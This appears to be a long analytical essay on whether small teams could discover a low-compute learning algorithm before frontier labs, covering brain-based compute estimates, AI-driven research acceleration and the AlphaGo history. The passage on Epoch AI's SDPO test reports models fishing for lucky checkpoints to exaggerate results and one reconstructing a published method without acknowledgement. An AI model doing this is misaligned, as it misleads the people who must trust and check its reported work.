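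*TasteVal* (2026) tests more directly how well AI systems choose experiments. A version of Claude Opus 5.0 set up to think for longer often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and listed conditions for stopping early. It got 1.38 times as much out of its experimental compute, at a 53% higher total cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero. Even a 2.18-fold gain would not make up for having a thousandth of a competitor's chips.

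How much compute a small team can save therefore depends on how large an experiment must be to show the discovery's benefit. The transformer already had a clear lead over the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which an H100 can perform in under three seconds. The benefit of Chinchilla scaling barely showed even in runs 100,000 times as large.

### Proving it against tuned rivals

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes how to divide a limited budget among runs of several sizes, using the mix that should give the smallest error when extrapolating to a larger run. The method can help compare model designs, but it is less useful for choosing training data, and researchers can't reliably predict many practical skills from small runs.

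Larger tests are expensive but cost far less than training a frontier model. The biggest runs in NVIDIA's comparison of Mamba with the transformer took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP each. Renting H100s for one run would now cost about $340,000. A fair comparison needs at least two such runs, plus smaller ones to tune the rival. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that people may recognise a new paradigm only at sufficient scale, and that reaching that scale could take a lot of extra engineering on software and hardware designed for something else.

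A very large gain would be easier to prove. Tuning a competing algorithm better can erase most of a modest gain like Muon's, but it can't account for a thousandfold gain. AlexNet's win in a single contest persuaded most of its field. The compute needed for proof is therefore mainly an obstacle for modest gains, and for scale-dependent ones that look modest in small runs.

### A training estimate from the brain

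Nobody can calculate how much compute an unknown algorithm will need for training. One place to start is the human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts about how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. The main method counts signals crossing synapses, the connections between neurons:

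10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second ≈ 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal between neurons, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough for a computer to match the human brain at tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that it would need more than 10²¹.

Another method estimates the compute needed to match the retina, whose functions computers can partly imitate, and scales up to the whole brain. An older calculation based on detecting edges and motion gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain. A calculation based on neural networks that predict the retina's signals gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, although these networks may use far more compute than the task requires. The science is unsettled, so 10¹⁵ is only a reasonable middle figure.

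Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used that figure to estimate the compute for a lifetime of learning. Thirty years is about a billion seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about three times GPT-3's training compute and a third of DeepSeek-V3's. According to Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Cotra gave this way of forecasting AI only 5% weight, even after allowing for computers being much less efficient than brains.

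### What the training run would cost

At the effective speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second assumed above, the calculation is:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 79 years on one H100

The run would take about 29 days on a thousand H100s. That is about 694,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.7 million at $2.50 per chip-hour.

Current prices are slightly higher. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts an H100 at $2.95 an hour in late November, which raises the total to $2.05 million. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53, which imply totals of $1.9 million and $2.5 million. As a rough check, DeepSeek-V3's training used about 3.3 times as much compute and cost less than $6 million.

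The uncertainty about the brain matters far more than the rental price. These figures use $2.95 an hour:

| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain at 10¹³ FLOP per second | 10²² | $20,000 | 7 hours |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | $2 million | 29 days |
| Brain at 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | $200 million | 8 years |
| Brain at 10¹⁵, algorithm 1,000 times less efficient | 10²⁷ | $2 billion | 79 years |

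The 29-day figure also assumes the system can gain thirty years of experience about 380 times as fast as a person. If it is only 100 times as fast, training will take about 110 days, however many chips the team rents. Byrnes doubts this will be a serious obstacle, because chips are about ten million times as fast as neurons, and video, books and simulations could provide most of the experience.

These costs are for one full run. Byrnes thinks one or two full runs might be enough after many smaller experiments, as he believes was the case for GPT-3. Ten full runs would cost about $20 million on the central estimate, which the billion-dollar start-ups could easily afford.

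### Byrnes's single graphics card

Byrnes expects even lower compute requirements. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. The card can perform at most about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

Byrnes reaches his estimate by lowering Carlsmith's numbers. He thinks the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals per second, and that one FLOP is enough for each. He then allows for a further reduction of perhaps a hundredfold, because engineers could program the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take far longer to do it by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes doesn't try to justify the hundredfold figure precisely.

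That estimate is for running a finished system. Byrnes cites an estimate that training a language model takes several hundred million times as much compute as using it for a year. But raising a person to the age of 20 takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that person's work. If a new algorithm had a similar ratio, hardware that could run it could also train it.

*Foom & Doom 1* predicts that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a thousandth would be 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. An RTX 4090 at full speed would need almost a year to do that much computation, and doing it on rented H100s would cost about $5,000.

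A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that the RTX 4090 can't reach its full speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on this kind of work. It reaches that speed only on dense matrix multiplication, which uses every number in large, orderly tables. Brain activity is sparse, with a few signals crossing a huge network at any moment, so a chip might spend most of its time fetching numbers from memory. The RTX 4090 can read about 10¹² bytes per second. If simulating one second of human thought required fetching one byte for each of 10¹⁴ signals, it would take the card 100 seconds.

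Byrnes thinks memory will not be a problem. He originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, all of which the card could read 100 times a second, and people seem to use only a small part of their knowledge at once. He raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after considering Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That much would not fit in the card's own memory, but Byrnes has kept his 75% estimate. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, expects training to take about 1,000 graphics cards, mainly for their memory.

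### Why early versions could need far more

Byrnes's 2023 estimate applies about three years after researchers widely know how to build such an AI. The first version could be much less efficient. Cotra's central guess was that a computer would need 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,000 times the brain-based figure. One reason was that many AI models already train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Another was that human inventions typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts, and 10 to 1,000 times as much to run.

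Byrnes replies that this counts the inefficiency of machines twice. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a computer imitating the brain might already draw 200 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000 for inefficiency would imply 200 megawatts. He also thinks a truly brain-like algorithm would learn from about as much data as a person does, so the amount of data current models need is irrelevant.

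This is a good reply about hardware, but it assumes that researchers copy the brain's algorithm well. Byrnes concedes that they may miss an important principle and make up for it with brute force, or add unnecessary components to the useful part. Earlier translation systems similarly combined attention with a recurrent network, which turned out to be unnecessary when the transformer worked without one.

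If the first version needs 10²⁷ FLOP, 100,000 H100s would take about 290 days to train it, and only a few companies or governments could pay for that. Efficiency would have to improve a thousandfold to bring the cost down to $2 million. That improvement would take nearly seven years at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, compared with three years in Greenblatt's example.

Byrnes doubts that the first human-level AI will need one of the world's largest clusters, because researchers do far more experimenting on small ones. A university group that found a promising method might improve it on the hardware it already had before it persuaded anyone to pay for a huge training run. This is plausible if the method works at all on a few chips.

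### Compute overhang

An algorithm that needed little compute could immediately use the enormous number of chips already installed, an available stock of hardware known as a compute overhang. Capability could then rise as fast as people can change their software, without waiting for new factories or data centres.

On the central brain-based estimate, 2.5 H100s could run one copy of the system at human speed, for about $7 an hour. A team that trained the system on 1,000 chips could immediately use them to run 400 copies. A company with 100,000 chips could run 40,000 copies, or try to train a much more capable system.

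Byrnes thinks it is already too late to avoid a large compute overhang by developing advanced AI sooner, which some people argue would be safer. People had reportedly bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, and he estimates that many of these GPUs could each run a human-level AI. He expects tens of thousands of people and organisations to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known. Such small training runs could also fall far below regulators' compute thresholds.

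If training costs $2 million, the group is smaller but still includes many companies, universities and wealthy individuals. They may also be able to get chips quickly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of computing power for rent in late November 2026, and days later its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that developers were adding to it. The surplus doesn't affect every chip equally, since the H100 price that EconoTimes tracks rose 2.1% in the last week of November.

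Frontier labs would still have the largest share of the overhang. If more compute makes the new system more capable, a lab that copied the algorithm could overtake its inventors within one training run. The inventors' best protection would be secrecy, or a system so capable that they had already won before anyone else finished training.

The new algorithm might also run poorly on existing chips. An algorithm that relies on dense matrix multiplication, as the transformer does, could run efficiently on most of them from the start. One that imitates the brain's sparse signals might use only a small fraction of their speed until engineers found a better way to run it or built new chips. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes guessed that turning rough research code into polished software for large clusters would take three to six years. He started from the seven years between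 AlexNet and GPT-2, then shortened the estimate because much of the money, expertise and equipment would carry over.

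## Would automated research find the new algorithm first?

A powerful algorithm that needs little compute would bypass automated AI research only if people found it before AI systems did, and they may not have long. AI systems already speed up research at frontier labs a good deal, although mostly by improving methods that people invented. It is less clear whether AI systems can invent a learning method themselves, and they have done badly in direct tests so far.

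### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025.

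The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when the sample includes other companies' models.

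METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, the pace without AI's help would be:

1 + (0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 1.2 times the earlier rate

Nobody outside can check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the speedup in three steps:

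1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic work, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of the desired gain. Cotra allows for a gain of 2 to 3 times, so labour has to rise 4 to 9 times.
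3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as before.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to conclude that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

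Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. It is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had. It based this conclusion on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

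The speedup surprised some specialists. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that is right, a small team has about a year to find the new algorithm first.

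### Strong on checkable tasks, weaker on judgement

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published results for publicly available models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure each model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

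The same models did much worse when success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This fits how companies train AI models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can easily reward a correct sum or a working program. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard the organisation sets for employees.

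Agents can write the code and run the experiments in a search for a new learning algorithm, but someone also has to decide which odd idea deserves six months of effort before it has produced a good score.

### A test of invention

Epoch AI tested invention directly by asking two models to match a discovery that people had made after the models' training data ended. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a reinforcement learning method for language models that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). They were a fairly small team of eleven, based at ETH Zurich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, MIT and Stanford rather than at frontier labs.

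The usual method gives a whole attempt one reward, so the model learns that its program failed but not which line was wrong. SDPO uses the model as its own teacher:

1. The model attempts a problem.
2. The testing software returns feedback, such as an error message about dividing by zero. A correct attempt at the same problem can also serve as feedback.
3. The model goes over its original attempt again with the feedback in view, and recalculates how likely each word now seems.
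4. Training makes a word more likely if the feedback raised its probability and less likely if the feedback lowered it.

The signal for each word is:

advantage = log(probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback)

The model gets a separate correction for every word. If the feedback lowers a word's probability from 60% to 15%, the advantage is log(0.25), or about −1.4. If it raises another word's probability from 20% to 60%, the advantage is about +1.1.

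On a set of competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with SDPO scored 48.8%, against 41.2% with a well-tuned version of the usual method. SDPO also reached the usual method's final score with a quarter as many attempts, and its gains grew with model size. This is a useful improvement, but far smaller than the one the transformer brought.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 performed when each was given 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, a training run took four GPUs about six hours, so 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for roughly 125 runs of that size.

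GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. By a more generous count it achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower, and it seems to have copied the useful part from earlier work. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by luck, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would have to check every claim made by a model that did this, which would offset some of the time saved.

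Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly reconstructing SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. So the models struggled both to come up with a good idea and to implement it.

The test was harsh in one respect, because Epoch AI picked SDPO, a known success, from a field in which thousands of people try things that don't work. Most human teams given the same starting point and budget would probably also have failed to match it. A fairer comparison would give hundreds of agents separate attempts and count how often one produced something as good. Frontier labs can afford to do that, but they would also need to tell real discoveries from lucky runs.

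### Research without a fixed score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without giving them a number to improve, as Epoch AI had. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

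The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This is a bad way to look for a new learning algorithm, because the first version often performs poorly and its inventors have to work out whether the idea or the execution is at fault.

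Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't explain them.

Newer models may be better at choosing experiments. In TasteVal, a test of experimental judgement published in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended research tasks while a separate coding agent ran them. It used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, from a pool of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

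The findings of TasteVal and of the study by Kirgis and colleagues can both be true, because an agent can be excellent at choosing the next experiment on a set problem and still fail to notice that the whole project needs a different approach. Opus 5.5 is also newer than Opus 4.8, so some of the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found may already have shrunk.

Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and develops open models, had agents compete in the kind of speed contest that produced Muon. The best agent closed about 82% of the gap between the starting program and the human record. It found and combined many smaller changes but did not come up with a fundamentally new method. Such work is valuable to a frontier lab, but a lab could do it for years without replacing the transformer.

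### Algorithms that machines have found

Machines have discovered algorithms when people set up the search and supplied a reliable score. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. It also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1%.

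Another DeepMind project came closer to the kind of discovery the bypass route depends on. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues had a neural network produce the rule by which other AI agents learn. Many agents used the rule in many different simulated environments, and the system repeatedly adjusted the network so that the next agents would learn better. The resulting rule beat the best hand-designed ones on a standard set of 57 Atari games and also worked well in games not used in the search.

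An automated search has already found a learning algorithm better than those designed by experts, at least for video games. Researchers still chose the rule's possible forms and the environments for testing it. The search also worked only because the games took so little compute that agents could play an enormous number of them. With language models, each trial of a new rule could require an expensive training run, and a search limited to small runs could miss an improvement that appears only at larger scale.

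### Originality in mathematics

The strongest evidence that AI can be original comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solutions to certain hard problems in a reasonable time. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

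Other proofs are less clear evidence of originality. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in 88 hours, or roughly a century of combined agent time. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, Live Science reported in September 2026. Claude shares credit for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician.

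Like the Riemann proof, a new construction counts against Byrnes's view of the limits of language models, but it is weaker evidence that they will soon find a new learning algorithm. A conjecture specifies exactly what to prove, whereas nobody has described the next learning algorithm as exactly. Luck also can't get a wrong proof past a proof checker, while Epoch AI's agents improved their scores just by repeating noisy experiments.

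This difference may not last. Mathematicians also used to think that finding the right construction required a kind of taste that computers lacked.

### What the labs would do if scaling stalled

Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that if scaling stalled, the labs would turn their full effort to finding new paradigms. He therefore disagrees with the many people who think superintelligence is far away because they doubt that language models will reach it.

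The automated research effort would be enormous. The experiments in the transformer paper would cost about $80 at today's prices, so a lab could run ten thousand projects of that size for $800,000. It could also assign hundreds of experienced researchers to the work, each with a team of agents, and test any promising result at large scale within days. A small team that had spent years on an unfashionable idea would suddenly be competing with very well-funded labs.

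Byrnes would reply that language models will remain tools and that the decisive idea will come from people. On this view, ten thousand agents looking for a new paradigm would mostly produce variations on existing ones. Byrnes would have predicted the results from Epoch AI and from Kirgis and colleagues, but not the Unique Games proof.

Even if Byrnes is right about the agents, the labs employ many of the people most likely to have the idea. His better defence is that a lab can't focus on a method whose importance nobody recognises. For example, Google had the money to build AlexNet first but didn't. A lab's managers might fund a hundred approaches and still miss the right one, especially if it looked worse than a language model at everything customers pay for.

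Alexander's argument also depends on scaling stalling, but progress at Anthropic is now twice as fast as it was. While the existing approach works this well, labs have less reason to look for alternatives, so small teams have few rivals in pursuing unusual ideas. But the same success gives the labs better automated researchers every few months. Small teams therefore have the best chance if language models improve enough to keep the labs focused on them but remain poor at inventing the algorithm that would replace them.

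### Public models help small teams too

A small team can use many of the same tools. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did a week of engineering for less than $1,500 in model use, plus GPU time. Five researchers who once needed a programmer for every idea can now try several ideas at once without having to persuade a manager first.

The labs still have an advantage, because they use stronger models before releasing them and can run far more copies. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely estimates the labs' advantage in compute for running AI at 10,000 to one.

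A simple model shows how this affects the race. Suppose that without AI, independent small teams would find a suitable algorithm about once in 20 years, which matches their record since 1986 if we count only methods that needed no later scaling. Suppose the labs would find one equally often. If discoveries arrive at random, the small teams' chance of being first is:

small teams' rate ÷ (small teams' rate + labs' rate)

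The speedups below are invented, apart from the tenfold one, which borrows Cotra's estimate for Anthropic:

| How AI changes the search | Small teams' speedup | Labs' speedup | Chance that a small team is first | Chance that a small team is first and succeeds within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1× | 1× | 50% | 5% |
| Equal help as a tool | 3× | 3× | 50% | 13% |
| More help for the labs | 3× | 10× | 23% | 11% |
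| Agents invent methods themselves | 3× | 100× | 3% | 3% |

In the third case, small teams lose most of the races, but the chance that one wins within a year is still more than twice as high as without AI. AI lowers the chance of a small team succeeding within the year only in the last case. Tests of mid-2026 models suggest that the last case hasn't arrived, since agents that can't match one academic paper with 3,000 GPU-hours are unlikely to speed up invention a hundredfold. The one-year figures also assume that small teams search as widely as before, which may not be true if the labs hire the people most likely to succeed.

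## How much warning would there be?

If a small team finds the algorithm first, other people may not learn of it straight away. The time they have to notice and respond falls into three intervals:

1. from the first paper to the first impressive result
2. from the first impressive result to human level
3. from human level to far beyond it

Earlier breakthroughs show how long a method can stay obscure. The board game Go is the best-documented case of AI progressing to human level and beyond.

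### Years in obscurity

Methods from independent small teams took a median of four years to lead their fields. That would be a long warning if anyone could tell which papers to worry about, but it is hard to tell from early results. The method in the first diffusion paper, published in 2015, didn't yet beat its rivals, and neither did the methods in a great many papers that led nowhere.

Suppose researchers publish 500 unusual learning methods a year, and one method every five years turns out to be important. Someone who raised the alarm over all of them would be right once in 2,500 times. An expert who could dismiss 99% of the failures and none of the successes would still raise about 25 false alarms for each correct one.

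The delay may also be shorter than in the past, because some of these methods needed faster hardware than was available at the time. An algorithm that ran well on chips people already own would avoid that delay.

In Go, the obscure period lasted less than a year. In December 2014 Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver published a paper on a neural network that predicted experts' moves. Some Go players online doubted that good predictions would make a program much stronger. All four researchers worked on DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a professional ten months after the paper came out.

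### Go programs before 2015

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first program for the board game Go to 1968. Programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and better than all humans in 2017, so they took at least 30 years to cross the human range.

From 2006 the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations and concentrates on the moves that win most often. These programs reached the level of strong amateurs, but top professionals could still beat them after giving them a three-stone head start, according to the University of Alberta's *computer go*.

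Elo ratings make it possible to compare programs that never played each other:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating lead ÷ 400))

A 200-point lead gives about a 76% chance of winning, and a 600-point lead about 97%.

### From Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) added two neural networks to tree search. The policy network identifies promising moves, so the search can ignore most of the others. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to rely on playing every game to the end. The policy network learned from 30 million moves by human experts, then improved by playing against itself (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*).

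AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in London between 5 and 9 October 2015. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016. On 9 March AlphaGo began a match against Lee Sedol, the top player of the previous decade, and went on to win 4–1. The public learned of the first result six weeks before the Lee match, five months after DeepMind did.

These are the main programs, with ratings from DeepMind. A TPU is a chip that Google designed for neural networks.

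| Program | Date | Elo rating | Authors of its paper | Hardware during play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Before AlphaGo | About 1,900 | – | 32 CPUs | Strong amateur level |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 20 | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | – | 48 TPUs | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | – | 4 TPUs | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
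| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 17 | 4 TPUs | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | No comparable figure | 13 | 4 TPUs | Beat an early AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

Hardware explains a good deal of the first jump. Programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops (computer-go.info, *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*). AlphaGo with a single GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone (Brundage 2016, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*). Adding hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level.

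Outsiders had other clues. According to Brundage, one or two people at Facebook had built a Go program with neural networks that gained two or three amateur grades in a few months. An experimental version of Zen, another leading program, also improved quickly around that time, reportedly because it too used neural networks.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasts made before the Fan Hui match varied widely. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that a program might need another ten years to win without a head start. Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing AI, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman play was at most five years away. The simplest forecast, made by Hiroshi Yamashita in 2011, was the most accurate. It extended the trend in program strength to predict that programs would overtake people in four years, and was off by about one year.

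On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that a program would beat a professional in 2016 rose from 30% to 90% in response to the news about Fan Hui, according to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021).

People were less sure about the Lee Sedol match. The day before it began, forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. (The 98% on Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) dates from after the first games.) Go players were more sceptical. In a forum poll, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), 80 of the 113 voters expected Lee to win.

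Lee had predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1. The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016) reports that he became less confident on the eve of the match and said AlphaGo could imitate human intuition "a little bit".

The published games against Fan Hui were a poor guide to AlphaGo's strength because they were five months old. AlphaGo had since gained about 600 Elo points, enough to beat its October version 97% of the time. When a system is improving this fast, even a clear public sign can lead people to underestimate it.

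### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the method:

1. A neural network gives each possible move a probability and predicts who will win.
2. A tree search uses these estimates to explore 1,600 continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone.
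3. The program uses the search to play complete games against itself.
4. Training brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its prediction closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the next round of games.

Leaving out a small term that discourages very large parameters, training minimises:

loss = (result − predicted result)² − sum over moves of (search's share × log of network's probability)

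The result is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network gave a move a 10% probability but the search chose it 60% of the time, training would raise that probability.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and after 36 hours overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match. DeepMind then trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, and the ratings imply that AlphaGo Lee would beat the larger version about once in 4,000 games.

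Seven of the paper's 17 authors designed and built the learning algorithm. By that count the team was small, but it had Google's resources. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* puts the probable cost at about $10 million. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that training took about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. The team also borrowed residual networks from image recognition, and these added over 600 rating points.

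Two months later Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied almost the same method to three games. Their program, AlphaZero, used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games. It overtook the leading chess program in four hours and AlphaGo Lee in eight.

### What Go implies about the last stretch

Byrnes and Greenblatt draw opposite conclusions from this history. Byrnes thinks that getting a system like AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman after that takes very little. He expects the next learning algorithm to behave the same way.

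Greenblatt measures the same stretch in compute. He places a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median Go player and strongly superhuman play 7.5 above it, a gap of 5.5. He estimates that AlphaZero gained roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations each time its compute grew tenfold:

extra compute = 10^(gap ÷ gain per tenfold increase)

A gain of 2.75, for example, gives 10², or 100, times as much compute. The full range gives about 24 to 560 times as much, which Greenblatt narrows to roughly 30 to 300.

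Part of the evidence comes from AlphaGo Zero, which rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of training. By hour 40 it had used less than three times as much compute as by hour 15, which suggests even faster progress than Greenblatt assumes. But he warns that comparing two moments in one training run can exaggerate the speed, because the settings may suit the end of the run better than the middle.

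The two readings are compatible because Greenblatt is counting compute and Byrnes is counting people's work. During those 25 hours, AlphaGo Zero crossed the top of the human range without anyone changing the algorithm. It still needed much more compute, but Google already had the chips. If a run reaches skilled play in one day and superhuman play needs 100 times as much compute, superhuman play takes 100 days on the same chips, or one day on 100 times as many.

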